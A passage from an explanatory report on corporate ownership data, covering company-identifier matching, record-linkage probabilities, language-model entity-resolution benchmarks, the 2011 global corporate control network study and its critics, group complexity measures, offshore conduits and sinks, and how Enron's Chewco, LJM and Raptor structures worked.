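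Company numbers also change. OpenCorporates, a firm that collects records from official registers, could no longer find some German companies from its data in the German register, mainly because courts had reorganized and companies had new numbers, according to a notice carried by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. OpenCorporates' *The local company number problem* (2026) draws on fifteen years of work with more than 200 million entities in over 140 jurisdictions, and concludes that local numbers are a fundamentally limited way to identify companies across borders. The LEI would identify them across borders, but less than 1 percent of the world's legal entities have one, according to OpenCorporates' *The entity-initiated problem*.

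Names are even less reliable. Open Ownership gives the example of BP America Inc and BP America Holdings Ltd, which are different companies in the same group. A company may also appear under an old name, an abbreviation or a misspelling, and fraudsters sometimes imitate a real company's name. Addresses have similar problems, because a company may list its registered office in one database and its headquarters in another.

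A partial remedy is to record which register issued each number. OpenCorporates puts a code for the jurisdiction in front of the company number. The directory org-id.guide has codes for hundreds of registers and other lists, and with its prefix the Nigerian number becomes NG-CAC-RC-671630. In a rival scheme it is NG.CR:671630, so the same registration can still appear under different identifiers.

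Open Ownership also develops the Beneficial Ownership Data Standard, a common format for publishing who owns what. Open Ownership's *Schema browser* describes a dataset as a series of statements, each about an entity, a person or a relationship between them. A statement about a British company can include both its Companies House number and its VAT number, each labelled with its source. Two publishers that include the Companies House number can then join their data without comparing names, but the format doesn't help if a publisher never collected the number.

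When both records include company numbers, matching is largely mechanical. GLEIF and OpenCorporates' *OpenCorporates ID to LEI mapping table* (2024) describes a strict rule that requires both the jurisdiction and the local company number to match. In April 2023 the mapping linked about 1.2 million of the 2.3 million LEIs then issued. Most of the others failed to match because the LEI belonged to a fund or another entity that wasn't a company, or because OpenCorporates did not yet cover the register.

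### Catalyst's subsidiary dataset

Catalyst Cooperative, which publishes open data on the American energy system, has tried to link the subsidiaries on companies' Exhibit 21 lists to other records. It wanted to know which electricity and gas utilities have the same owners because utilities often sit inside several layers of holding companies, as its *PUDL awarded NSF POSE grant* explains.

The lists come in many layouts, so Catalyst Cooperative trained a model to read them. *SEC 10-K Ownership Data Extraction Modeling* describes how staff labelled 160 exhibits by hand and taught the model to classify each word as part of a subsidiary's name, a location, an ownership percentage or none of these. The model was right about 95 percent of the time. Rules then arranged the words into rows.

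Some subsidiaries file their own annual reports and so have a permanent SEC number. Catalyst Cooperative finds them by comparing the subsidiaries with all the companies that file. Its *core_sec10k__assn_exhibit_21_subsidiaries_and_filers* says a pair matches if the name and place of incorporation are the same. The modelling notes describe a slightly looser rule, in which a match depends on the name and the place is used only to choose between several candidates.

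Either version should find a large subsidiary that has its own public investors and spells its name consistently. But a rule that matches only identical names would treat Google Inc. and its later form, Google LLC, as two companies. It would also treat today's Google LLC and the 2010 subsidiary of the same name as one company if both were formed in Delaware, though they were probably different companies.

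Fewer than 2 percent of the subsidiary records match a filer, according to Catalyst Cooperative's *U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Form 10-K*. Most subsidiaries are too small to file, so they have no filer to match. But spot checks also found many matches that a person could easily find and the process had missed, often because of a small difference in spelling. Some subsidiaries matched in most years but not in one. Catalyst accepted such gaps to keep wrong links rare.

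### Calculating the probability of a match

Catalyst had more information when it linked the filers themselves to electric utilities, because those records include addresses. It used Splink, a free program based on a method that the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969. The method weighs each piece of evidence, so two records can match even if some details differ.

The first step is to normalize the names by removing differences that carry no information. "SOLAR LEASING, L.L.C." and "Solar Leasing LLC" both become "solar leasing" once capitals, punctuation and legal forms are gone. Normalizing can also remove differences that matter. One rule in Catalyst Cooperative's *Source code for pudl.analysis.record_linkage.name_cleaner* deletes words in parentheses, which would give Solar Leasing (Spain) and Solar Leasing (Italy) the same name.

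The next step is blocking, in which the program compares only records that have something in common, such as a word in the name or a postcode. Comparing every record with every other is impractical, since a list of 114,230 companies contains about 6.5 billion pairs. The program misses any match among the pairs it skips, however good the later steps are.

For each remaining pair of records, the program checks whether each field agrees. How strongly an agreement suggests a match depends on two probabilities. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees when the records describe the same company, which is below 1 because of typing errors and out-of-date entries. The second, u, is the chance that the field agrees when the companies are different. Dividing m by u shows how many times as common the agreement is among records of the same company as among records of different companies.

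Suppose an analyst searches for Brands, a company in the imaginary group, in an international database of about a million companies. Before the analyst compares any records, the odds that a given record is the right one are 1 to 1,000,000. The figures below are invented.

| Field that agrees | m | u | m/u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.95 | 0.001 | 950 |
| Jurisdiction | 0.98 | 0.1 | 9.8 |
| Address | 0.8 | 0.0001 | 8,000 |

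Multiplying the three ratios gives about 74.5 million. Multiplying that by the prior odds gives odds of 74.5 to 1, so the match is about 99 percent likely.

Now suppose the address belongs to a formation agent that thousands of companies use. Two different companies might then agree on address 5 percent of the time, which makes u 0.05 and the ratio 16. The same three agreements now give odds of about 0.15 to 1, or a probability of 13 percent. Using a separate u for rare and common values, so that agreement on a rare value counts for more, makes a large difference in company data.

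Disagreement also counts as evidence, with the ratio (1 − m)/(1 − u). If Brands had moved, so that the addresses differed, the ratio for address would be about 0.2 and the probability would fall to 0.2 percent. If the address was the same but someone had misspelled the name, the probability would be 0.4 percent. One typing error would lose the match, so most programs give nearly identical names a separate ratio.

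Fellegi and Sunter proposed two cut-off scores. The program links pairs above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one, and leaves the rest to a human reviewer. The pair at the agent's address might well go to the reviewer.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the fields are independent, meaning that among different companies, agreement on one field doesn't make agreement on another more likely. Corporate groups often break this assumption, because sister companies tend to have similar names and the same office. Suppose half of all different companies whose names agree after normalizing also have the same address. The address ratio should then be 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and the true probability is about 1.5 percent, but the program would still report 99 percent. Its mistakes are therefore likely to be concentrated inside large groups, where an investigator most wants an accurate count.

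### How errors create false growth

Suppose a parent company lists forty subsidiaries, and one year a new employee writes "Limited" instead of "Ltd" in every name. Under a rule that requires identical names, forty companies appear to vanish and forty new ones appear to replace them. An analyst who counts only the new names would see the burst of subsidiaries that the claim about AI-run organizations predicts. Counting the missing names too would show that the total had not changed, and the analyst might then guess the cause.

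Catalyst's data are open to this error. Catalyst identifies each subsidiary by joining the parent's SEC number to the subsidiary's name and location. A change of spelling or owner produces a new identifier, and a subsidiary that two companies list at the same time has two. The filers that Catalyst found among the subsidiaries have about 3.5 identifiers each on average, which Catalyst attributes to companies appearing under different owners. Counting identifiers as companies would overstate the number of these subsidiaries more than threefold. Catalyst warns against using the data to track ownership in bulk over time but considers them suitable for case studies of a single group.

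A processing mistake caused a larger distortion. Catalyst's program captured no subsidiaries from reports filed in the first quarter of each year from 2018 to 2022, and about 80 percent of companies file in that quarter. If those companies' lists are about as long as everyone else's, the recorded number of subsidiaries would fall by four-fifths in 2018 and grow fivefold in 2023, even if the companies had not changed. Catalyst has documented the gap but is not updating the data.

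Data in the Beneficial Ownership Data Standard can mislead a careless user in a different way, because each record is a statement rather than a unique entity. Open Ownership's version of the LEI data has 5.2 million entity statements, but only about 3 million name an entity, and most of the rest are placeholders for unknown parents. Nearly 319,000 of the statements replace earlier ones, so an entity whose details changed can also appear more than once.

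False matches are rarer under a strict rule but do more damage. If a program confuses Brands with an unrelated company that has forty subsidiaries, it adds all forty to Parent's group at once. A false match can also hide real growth, because a new company that the program merges with an old one of the same name never appears as new.

Errors in the data can create ownership patterns that look suspicious. CorpWatch, a campaign group, built an earlier dataset from the same exhibits, and OpenSanctions repeats CorpWatch's warning that some corporate groups in it form loops. This can happen because companies appear as both parents and children, or because several SEC numbers refer to one filing. Global Witness treated loops of companies on the British register as a warning sign. An investigator who found one in the CorpWatch data would have to read the original filings before treating it as suspicious.

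### How accurate current tools are

Language models are now very good at deciding whether two records describe the same thing. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) tested them on records from sanctions lists, company registers and similar sources in 45 jurisdictions. Human analysts had already judged most of the records. The main measure, the F1 score, combines the share of proposed matches that are correct with the share of true matches found. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 99.0 percent, a much smaller open model that an investigator could run privately scored 98.2 percent, and the older rule-based program scored 91.3 percent.

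These scores overstate how well all the tools work. Answering "same" every time would have scored 87 percent, because most of the pairs were true matches, and a third of them were linked records that had been merged automatically. Only 23 percent of the pairs were companies or other organizations, and the study doesn't score them separately. Its error counts are more informative. Of the pairs that were really different, the rule-based program wrongly merged about 62 percent, and GPT-4o about 4 percent. OpenSanctions had set the rule-based program to flag anything doubtful for its analysts, since missing a sanctioned person can have serious consequences. The language models mostly failed on names in different alphabets and on trivial differences, such as a date that was off by one.

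*Beyond Traditional Algorithms* (2025), which tested language models on variations of Portuguese company names, found that abbreviations and changes of wording still caused trouble.

Recognizing one company in two records is only half of the task, because an entity graph also needs to show which different companies belong together. Gupta (2026), in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, tested this with US government contracts, for which suppliers must report their ultimate parent. The results depended almost entirely on the names:

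| Names of subsidiary and parent | Share of true links | Links found by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Identical after normalizing | 55.0% | 100% |
| At least one distinctive word in common | 21.5% | 64.3% |
| No distinctive word in common | 23.5% | 4.7% |

HEICO owns Blue Aerospace, but their names are unrelated. Addresses hardly helped, because only 5.9 percent of the parents had won contracts themselves and the data contained no address for the rest. Seven blocking methods together selected 13 million pairs for comparison, but these included only 6.8 percent of the links between companies with unrelated names, so the rest never reached the matching stage.

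A broader search produces more false links. One of the better methods wrongly linked 3.2 percent of the unrelated pairs that had passed blocking. At that rate, 13 million pairs would yield more than 400,000 false links, while the whole test contained fewer than 14,000 true ones. Only about one family in six was exactly right.

Most of the links between companies with unrelated names were genuine. Gupta looked for 794 of them in the parents' Exhibit 21 lists and found 64.2 percent, compared with 0.16 percent in the lists of randomly chosen parents. Some of the missing ones may be subsidiaries too small to require listing. The government's data were also unreliable. For 248 suppliers with a parent in two versions of the registration data, the parent's name matched only 73.8 percent of the time. One moving company appeared as the parent of 103 waste-management businesses. Gupta tried to remove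 such errors automatically by flagging families with dissimilar names, but the rule also flagged real conglomerates, including Berkshire Hathaway.

Gupta did not test whether a large language model could name the owner of Blue Aerospace from its training data alone. It might be able to, since HEICO's filings are public. But it could not name the owner of a company formed last week under an unrelated name, unless someone had published a document connecting the company to its owner.

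## The 2011 map of global corporate control and how ownership complexity is measured

Matching company records produces an entity graph, but who controls whom and how complicated a group is still have to be calculated from it. The best-known calculation for the world's large companies is by Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011) at ETH Zurich. In *The network of global corporate control*, they concluded that 147 companies, most of them financial, held nearly 40 percent of the control over the world's multinationals. Newspapers reported that 147 companies control the world. How much the figure means depends on how the researchers traced ownership through chains and loops, and on what they counted as control.

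### Chains and loops

If an investor owns 51 percent of company X, X owns 51 percent of Y, and Y owns 51 percent of Z, the investor controls Z but has a claim on only about 13 percent of its profits (0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51). Economists call this structure a pyramid. It lets the investor direct Z while others bear most of its losses.

A loop is harder to calculate, because there is no last company at which to stop multiplying. Suppose an investor owns 50 percent of A, company B owns the other 50 percent of A, and A owns 40 percent of B. The investor owns part of B through A, which adds a little to the investor's share of A, which adds a little more to the share of B, and so on. If a is the investor's full share of A and b is the full share of B, then:

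a = 0.5 + 0.5b

b = 0.4a

Replacing b in the first equation gives a = 0.5 + 0.2a, so a is 0.625 and b is 0.25. The investor's full share is 62.5 percent of A and 25 percent of B, although A's list of shareholders shows only 50 percent and B's doesn't include the investor.

For thousands of companies, the same calculation uses a matrix W, a table in which row i, column j gives the share of company j that company i owns directly. Multiplying W by itself gives W², the stakes held through one intermediate company, and W³ gives those held through two. The full stakes, known as integrated ownership, are the sum W + W² + W³ + …, which equals (I − W)⁻¹W, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the example, the investor's share of A is 0.5 directly, 0.1 after one trip around the loop, 0.02 after two, and so on, which again adds up to 0.625.

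The formula gives the right share of profits for an outside investor, but it exaggerates the holdings of companies inside a loop. It gives A 50 percent of B instead of 40 percent, because it counts the path from A to B, back to A and into B again. In a dense cluster of cross-holdings the error can be very large. Vitali and colleagues give an example of six companies worth 1 each, in which the formula gives one company a value of 55. They corrected this by removing, for each company in turn, every link that leads back to it, which reduced the 55 to about 4.7.

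The calculation needs a different correction for outside shareholders. If A owns all of B, B owns 99 percent of A, and an investor owns the last 1 percent of A, the investor has a claim on all the profits because there is no other outsider. But 1 percent of the votes hardly gives the investor control of the two companies. The researchers therefore gave outside shareholders credit only for the part of such a cluster that its members do not hold.

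### Turning shares into control

Control has to be estimated from ownership records, and Vitali and colleagues tried three rules for doing so. Under the threshold rule, which they used for their main results, a shareholder with more than 50 percent has all the control and the others have none. Under the linear rule, control equals the share owned. The relative rule squares each shareholder's stake and divides the result by the sum of all the squares, which favours a shareholder whose stake is much larger than the rest.

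The rules can give very different results for the same company. If one shareholder has 20 percent and forty others have 2 percent each, the largest shareholder has no control under the threshold rule, 20 percent under the linear rule and 71 percent under the relative rule.

After choosing a rule, the researchers added up the revenue of all the multinationals that each shareholder could influence, directly or through other companies, and called the total its network control. Walmart was near the top by revenue, but its network control was zero because it held no shares in other multinationals.

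### The bow tie and its core

The data came from Orbis, a commercial database that combines company registers and other national sources. The 2007 edition covered about 37 million companies and people and 13 million ownership links. The researchers selected companies that held stakes of at least 10 percent in companies in more than one country. If a selected company belonged to a group with a listed parent, they kept only the parent, so they included Coca-Cola but not its bottling subsidiaries. This left 43,060 multinationals. The researchers then traced ownership links down to everything these companies owned and up to everyone who owned them, which produced a network of 600,508 companies and people with 1,006,987 links.

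About three-quarters of the network forms a single connected piece, which the researchers compared to a bow tie. The knot is a core of 1,318 companies (1,347 in one passage), each of which owns part of every other, directly or indirectly. One side consists of shareholders who own parts of the core, and the other consists of companies that the core partly owns.

| Part of the network | Companies and people | Share of multinationals' revenue |
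|---|---|---|
| Owners of the core | 5,616 | 2.2% |
| Core | 1,318 | 18.7% |
| Companies the core partly owns | 324,561 | 59.9% |
| Side branches of the bow tie | 131,511 | 13.5% |
| Separate, smaller networks | 137,502 | 5.8% |

Members of the core together held about three-quarters of the shares in one another. Control was far more concentrated than revenue. The top 737 shareholders, 0.6 percent of the total, held 80 percent of the network control, and the 147 multinationals among them that belonged to the core held 38 percent. Barclays ranked first, with about 4 percent, and Lehman Brothers, which failed a year later, ranked 34th.

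### Do fund managers control what they hold?

Faust (2014), in *"Global Corporate Control"?*, argues that the core is largely a product of how the study treated investment funds. Many banks own fund managers, which buy shares with their clients' money. The shares belong to the clients, who keep them even if the bank fails, and the bank earns only fees. By crediting these shares to the bank, the study made banks look like the owners of industry. Banks' own shareholdings were disappearing, at least in Germany, where official figures cited by Faust show that the number of stakes banks and big insurers held in the country's hundred largest companies fell from 76 in 1996 to 11 in 2008.

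Fund holdings can also create the loops that define the core. Big banks are in every major share index, so most large funds hold their shares. If two banks each own a fund manager that holds shares in the other bank, the banks appear in the data as owning each other, even if neither decided to invest in the other.

Barclays owed much of its position to its fund business, which it sold to BlackRock in 2009. Faust expected BlackRock to take first place if anyone repeated the study. He also suspected double counting. State Street, in fifth place, mainly looks after shares for other funds, and Capital Group companies appear twice in the top fifty.

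Fund managers can usually vote the shares they hold, regardless of who receives the profits. But the economist Matthew Jackson pointed out in Science News that shareholders may not use their votes. Gerald Davis of the University of Michigan compared the study to a view of the moon through a telescope rather than a street map.

Vitali and colleagues had expected some of this criticism. They defined control as the ability to influence a company, whether or not a shareholder uses it, and noted that investors can press managers in private without a vote. They also counted only 49 mutual funds among the 737 top holders, but that count doesn't answer Faust, whose objection concerns banks and insurers that own fund managers. *The Architecture of Power*, a later study by two of the three researchers (Glattfelder and Battiston, 2019), gives a better reply. It notes that even BlackRock, most of whose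 funds follow an index, had pressed energy companies to assess their climate risks.

This is evidence that fund managers sometimes use their power, but not that the core acts together. Faust's own research suggested that even the funds of a single bank had no common policy on influencing companies. According to the 2011 study itself, no one had shown whether the core had ever acted as a bloc. The study's results are better evidence of where voting rights are concentrated than of who runs the world's companies.

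### Missing data and the choice of rule

Orbis is also incomplete. *Uncovering Offshore Financial Centers* (Garcia-Bernardo, Fichtner and colleagues, 2017) used a later edition and found that it covered rich countries better than poor ones. That edition lacked many Delaware companies, which do not have to file the information, and secretive jurisdictions reported companies inconsistently. Companies missing from Orbis are therefore more likely to be offshore than those it includes.

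Small shareholders are often missing too. Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues adjusted the recorded stakes to make up for them, using a method from the 2011 study. If the adjustment scales the recorded stakes up to 100 percent, it can make a minor shareholder appear to control a company. For example, if a company's only recorded shareholders were two fund managers with 6 and 3 percent, the first would appear to own two-thirds of it, enough for full control under the threshold rule.

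Changing the rule made little difference to the main result. The leading companies in the core had 38.4 percent of network control under the threshold rule, 39.5 percent under the linear rule and 37.3 percent under the relative rule, although their number varied from 122 to 151. But all three rules start from the same recorded stakes, so any error in crediting clients' shares to banks would affect all of them. They also don't account for national law. In Germany, for example, employees have seats on the supervisory boards of many large companies, which limits what shareholders can do.

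### Measuring how complex a group is

Measures of complexity usually describe the subsidiaries below a company, whereas network control describes the shareholders above it. The simplest measure counts the entities in the group. Others use the group's depth (the number of levels below the parent), the number of countries, or the number of circular holdings. *Business Groups as Hierarchies of Firms* (Altomonte and Rungi, 2013) combines several levels into one index based on entropy, a measure of how evenly things are spread across categories.

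| Measure | What it picks up | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Entity count | The number of subsidiaries | How they are arranged |
| Depth | The longest line of control below the parent | How many subsidiaries are at each level |
| Number of countries | Geographical spread | New subsidiaries in countries the group already uses |
| Circular holdings | Companies that partly own themselves through others | Chains without a loop, however long |
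| Altomonte and Rungi's index | The spread of subsidiaries over levels | The total number, countries and loops |

The measures can rank the same groups differently. In 2010 General Motors had 659 subsidiaries and Mitsubishi had 652, but General Motors had up to eight levels and Mitsubishi no more than three. Rungi, Morrison and Pammolli (2017), in *Global ownership and corporate control networks*, counted 389 subsidiaries in 79 countries for Microsoft, nearly all under one clear parent. For Toyota they counted 2,239 in 125 countries, under eight parent companies that each held a minority stake in the other seven.

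Some complexity is normal. In data on 53.5 million companies, Rungi and colleagues found that parents controlled 54 percent of foreign subsidiaries through at least one other subsidiary, compared with 15 percent of domestic ones. Round-tripping, in which an investor goes abroad and then back into the home country, made up only 1.3 percent of foreign subsidiaries. Circular holdings are rare too. In the 2011 network, pairs of companies that directly owned parts of each other accounted for 0.44 percent of the links. Companies set up such holdings for ordinary reasons, including protection against takeovers.

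Altomonte and Rungi's index is the most elaborate of these measures. A direct subsidiary is at level 1, a subsidiary of that subsidiary is at level 2, and so on. If a group has N subsidiaries, of which n are at level l, that level adds

l × (n/N) × log₂(N/n)

to the index. The part after the first multiplication sign is ordinary entropy, which treats all levels alike. The two economists multiplied it by l because they expected distant subsidiaries to be harder to coordinate.

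A parent with only direct subsidiaries scores zero, whether it has one or four hundred. A group with 20 subsidiaries at level 1 and 20 at level 2 scores 1.5 (1 × 0.5 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 × 1). If the parent then forms 40 more direct subsidiaries, the group doubles in size but its score falls to 1.31, because three-quarters of its subsidiaries are now at the same level. If the 40 go to a new third level instead, the score doubles to 3. The score could therefore stay the same when a group forms many new companies, or even fall as if the group had become simpler.

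Altomonte and Rungi designed the index to study productivity. Among the groups with enough data to test, they found that subsidiaries of more complex groups were more productive, up to about 550 subsidiaries or five levels of control, after which the relationship reversed. This result does not show whether complexity also goes with misconduct. Large groups were rare in their full set of 270,374, where 57 percent had a single subsidiary and only 0.7 percent had more than 100.

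Their definition of a group also affects every score. They counted a company as a subsidiary only if the parent held a majority of its votes, directly or through other subsidiaries. This puts each company in just one group but leaves out companies that a parent controls through a large minority stake or a contract.

### Conduits and sinks

None of these measures accounts for which countries a group uses. Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues studied this with Orbis data from November 2015 on 98 million companies and 71 million ownership links. They traced ownership chains across borders and valued each chain by multiplying the revenue of the company at the bottom by every ownership stake above it.

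The researchers defined a sink as a country where an unusual amount of value stops. To find sinks, they subtracted the value leaving each country from the value arriving there, then divided the result by all the value in the network. A country was a sink if this share was more than ten times its share of world economic output. They found 24 sinks, including the British Virgin Islands, Bermuda and Luxembourg.

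A conduit is a country in the middle of chains that lead to or from a sink. If a Bermudian company owned Holding, the Dutch company in the imaginary group, the chain from Solar in Spain through Holding to Bermuda would add to the Dutch score. A country qualified if its share of this traffic, in both directions, exceeded its share of world output. The five large conduits were the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Singapore and Ireland.

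The method identified Taiwan, which earlier rankings had missed because Taiwan did not take part in the international investment statistics they used. It did not classify Panama as a sink, despite the Panama Papers. The study covered only corporate structures, not private wealth, and Panama attracts individuals more than corporate groups. Most of the companies in the Panama Papers were in the British Virgin Islands. Offshore companies are the most likely to be missing from Orbis, so the researchers regarded their estimates of offshore activity as a lower bound.

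A subsidiary in a conduit country may be a sign that a corporate group is trying to save tax, but it is weak evidence that anyone is hiding the group's owners. Companies choose the five large conduits partly for their tax treaties and reliable courts, and also use them heavily for investments that never reach a sink.

### Finding the ultimate controller

The usual way to find a company's ultimate controller is to trace ownership upwards through shareholders whose votes exceed a fixed threshold, such as 20 percent, until reaching a person or organization that nobody else controls. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) criticizes this method for overlooking minority shareholders and intermediaries that have influence without reaching the threshold.

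Pannone, Abeltino and colleagues (2026), in *Financial Intermediaries and Capital Centralization in Global FDI*, instead estimate how often each shareholder would be decisive. Their simulation repeatedly adds a company's shareholders to a coalition until one of them pushes the combined stake over the control threshold. If three shareholders have 40, 35 and 25 percent, any two make a majority, so each is decisive a third of the time. The threshold rule would give none of them control. The simulation then passes control up through the decisive shareholder's own owners. A companion measure also credits the intermediate companies in the chain.

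Pannone and colleagues adapted these measures to examine one company at a time and applied them to the Italian bank UniCredit and the energy company Enel. They concluded that control comes from a small set of connected financial intermediaries as well as from the ultimate owners. The method does better than a fixed threshold when ownership is scattered, but real shareholders do not form coalitions at random, and some never vote.

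A complicated ownership network usually has many owners at the top. In *Who Owns the Online Media?*, Matter and Widmer (2026) traced the owners of thousands of news websites in ten countries through as many as 22 levels of ownership. The number of companies and people in a website's network correlated at 0.91 with the number of ultimate owners, and a large network very rarely led to a single owner. The researchers therefore attribute most of the complexity to scattered shareholdings and see little sign of one owner hiding behind many companies.

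Their data could have missed some hidden owners. Like most such studies, theirs treated a company with no recorded owner as the end of the chain, so a shell company whose real owner was missing from Orbis would count as an ultimate owner. In *The Globalization of Corporate Control*, Fonseca, Nikalexi and Papaioannou (2022) identified the controllers of 22,000 listed companies, and they also warn that shell companies in offshore centres often hide who the controllers are.

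### Changes over time

The claim about AI-run organizations concerns a sudden change, but most of these studies describe ownership at a single date. The 2011 map used data from 2007, Altomonte and Rungi used 2010, and the work on conduits and sinks used 2015. Fonseca and colleagues compared 2012 with 2019, and Matter and Widmer compared 2020 with 2023. Comparisons made years apart can show that ownership has changed, but not whether forty companies appeared in one month or over several years.

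Glattfelder and Battiston came closest to tracking change, using yearly snapshots of the whole Orbis network from 2007 to 2012. Between 2008 and 2009, during the financial crisis, the core lost about a quarter of its members. The most influential group within the core had between 101 and 150 members each year, and 70 members remained in it throughout. They concluded that the crisis had barely disturbed the concentration of power.

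The same snapshots show that a simple count can be unreliable. The number of companies and shareholders in the network rose from 16.6 million to 35.8 million in five years, while the largest connected piece stayed at around 6.7 million. Much of the growth may have come from changes in the database. Altomonte and Rungi report that Orbis greatly expanded its coverage from 2009, especially of Japan and the United States, so an American group could have seemed to gain many subsidiaries in those years without forming any.

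With dated records, an analyst could calculate any of these measures monthly. The entity count would be the most useful for spotting a burst of new subsidiaries, since it rises with each one, wherever in the group it sits. But like the other measures, it covers only companies linked to the parent in the data, so forty new companies with a nominee as their recorded shareholder would not change any of Parent's scores.

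## Enron, and whether complex structures predict tax avoidance and misconduct

Complexity can help detect misconduct only if the two tend to occur together. Enron, a Houston energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001, had both. It had about 3,500 subsidiaries and affiliates, and its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, made at least $30 million from partnerships that traded with the company. But the most damaging entities were few, and Enron's accounts did not treat them as subsidiaries.

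### What the 3,500 entities were for

Staff of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation (2003) spent a year investigating Enron. They counted about 1,300 foreign entities, roughly 80 percent of them inactive shells. Enron had 441 entities in the Cayman Islands, which have never taxed company profits, but most of these were inactive and made little difference to Enron's taxes.

From 1996 to 1999, Enron reported profits of $2.3 billion to shareholders but losses of $3 billion on its tax returns, and it paid no federal income tax. Ordinary deductions, such as those for employees' stock options, were part of the reason. The investigators focused on 12 large transactions that Enron expected to save it about $2 billion in tax, mostly in later years.

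Four of the 12 aimed to deduct the same loss twice. In a simplified version, a company gives its subsidiary an asset that cost $100 million and is now worth $20 million, and receives shares in return. If tax law treats both the asset and the shares as having cost $100 million, selling each for $20 million produces two deductions of $80 million from a single loss.

Enron wanted the deals mainly for the profits it could report. By the end of 2001 it had recorded $651 million of accounting income from them but saved $257 million in tax. Years later, an inspector examining one of the deals had to piece together its terms from many documents and guess what the parties had intended. Enron's own managers had ordered this complexity, and it made the tax authority's work harder. The Joint Committee on Taxation staff wrote that Enron "excelled at making complexity an ally". They recommended annual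 reports on foreign entities that tax law treats as part of their owner.

### How Chewco worked

Fastow's entities were a separate matter, which Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002) examined for Enron's board in *Report of Investigation*. Many were special purpose entities. Accounting rules let Enron leave such an entity's debts off its own balance sheet if an independent owner controlled the entity, invested an amount equal to at least 3 percent of the entity's assets, and kept that money at risk.

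In 1993 Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, each put $250 million into an investment partnership called JEDI. They controlled it jointly, so Enron did not consolidate it. In 1997 Enron wanted to buy out CalPERS for $383 million, and it needed a new partner to keep JEDI's debts off its books.

Fastow proposed to run the new partner himself and named it Chewco, after the Star Wars character Chewbacca. Lawyers told him that Enron would have to disclose his role to shareholders, so he was replaced by Michael Kopper, who worked for him and was too junior for the disclosure rule to apply. Kopper still needed approval from Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, who said nobody had asked him. The lawyers prepared the papers in about 48 hours.

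Chewco raised almost all the $383 million by borrowing. Barclays lent $240 million, which Enron guaranteed, and JEDI itself advanced $132 million. The remaining $11.5 million was supposed to be the independent 3 percent. Of that, $125,000 was real investment, held by Kopper and a friend, William Dodson. The rest also came from Barclays, through two companies called Big River and Little River. The documents let the bank call this money a loan and Enron call it equity, a common practice at the time.

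Barclays then demanded $6.6 million in cash as security, and JEDI paid it. Money secured by cash is not at risk, so at most $4.9 million counted, or about 1.3 percent. Chewco therefore failed the test, which meant JEDI failed too. When Enron corrected its accounts in November 2001, Chewco and JEDI added $711 million to its reported debt for 1997. By then Enron had bought Chewco out, and Kopper and Dodson had received more than $10 million.

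### LJM and the Raptors

In 1999 Fastow set up two partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, this time with the board's approval. Outside investors, about 50 of them in LJM2, supplied most of the money. The partnerships made more than 20 deals with Enron in two years. Near the end of two quarters in 1999, they bought stakes in seven assets that Enron wanted off its books, and Enron later bought five of them back. The partnerships made a profit every time, even when the asset seemed to have lost value.

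Other deals claimed to be hedges. In a real hedge, a company pays an outsider to bear the loss if an investment falls in value. Enron's largest hedges used four special purpose entities known as the Raptors. The first, Talon, dates from April 2000 and worked as follows:

1. LJM2 put $30 million in cash into Talon as the independent investment. Enron contributed its own shares and rights to more of them, with a market value of about $537 million, along with a $50 million promissory note.
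2. Enron paid Talon $41 million for the right to sell it Enron shares at $57.50 each, when the market price was $68. This was a bet against Enron's own shares, and Talon could not have paid in full if they had fallen far.
3. Talon passed $41 million to LJM2, which had now recovered its investment with a profit. For accounting purposes, the original $30 million was still at risk.
4. Talon promised to pay Enron for any fall in the value of certain Enron investments. If they fell by $100 million, Enron recorded a $100 million loss and a matching claim on Talon, so its profit did not change.

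Talon could pay large claims only with Enron's own shares, so Enron was insuring itself. The arrangement worked only as long as the share price held up. Enron reported pre-tax earnings of $1.5 billion for the five quarters from July 2000 to September 2001, before the cost of closing the Raptors. Without income from the Raptors, the figure would have been $429 million.

By March 2001 both the investments and Enron's shares had fallen, and the Raptors were about $500 million short. To avoid reporting the loss, managers gave the Raptors contracts for more than $800 million of Enron shares. The shares kept falling, and Enron closed the Raptors in September. It announced the resulting losses on October 16 and filed for bankruptcy less than seven weeks later.

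### What the directors knew

The board had approved much of this, though important facts apparently never reached it.

| Structure | What the directors approved | What they were apparently missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chewco | Enron's guarantee of its loans | Kopper's role |
| LJM1 and LJM2 | Fastow's running both | The size of his profits, Kopper's stake and the repurchases |
| Talon (Raptor I) | Its creation, using Enron's own shares | The understanding that LJM2 would get its money back first |
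| Raptor III | Nothing | Its creation |
| The March 2001 rescue | Nothing | The $500 million shortfall and the new share contracts |

The directors had also received warnings. According to notes from the meeting on Talon, it "does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L [profit and loss] volatility", which means it was not a real hedge. A list of the risks began with "accounting scrutiny". Powers and colleagues believe these points should have led to detailed questions, but the directors seem to have been reassured by the approval of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen.

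The board knew that Fastow had a conflict of interest and relied on senior managers to check his deals. Those managers gave the deals less scrutiny than the directors believed. In May 2000 Fastow told the finance committee to expect LJM2 to return about 18 percent a year, but that October he showed LJM2's investors a projection of 51 percent. Nobody on the board asked how much he was earning until October 2001, after press reports. Most of Enron's principals therefore knew that the partnerships existed but not what they did or who was profiting.

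This account comes partly from people with an interest in it. The board commissioned the report, and Winokur had chaired the finance committee, although he took no part in judging the board's conduct. Fastow and Kopper refused to answer most questions. Jeffrey Skilling, then the company's president, said he had approved Kopper's role in Chewco and believed he had told the board, but the investigators found no record of it. In the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*, a spokesman for Andersen called the report "extremely self-serving". But minutes and presentation slides support much of the report, including several findings that embarrass the directors.

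### What outsiders could have read

Enron disclosed more in its filings than its later reputation suggests. In its 2001 proxy statement, the document sent to shareholders before their annual meeting, Enron named Fastow as the manager of LJM2's general partner and disclosed four financing vehicles with derivatives covering about $2.1 billion. In its annual report for 2000, Enron reported revenue of about $500 million from these derivatives and said this revenue had offset losses on investments.

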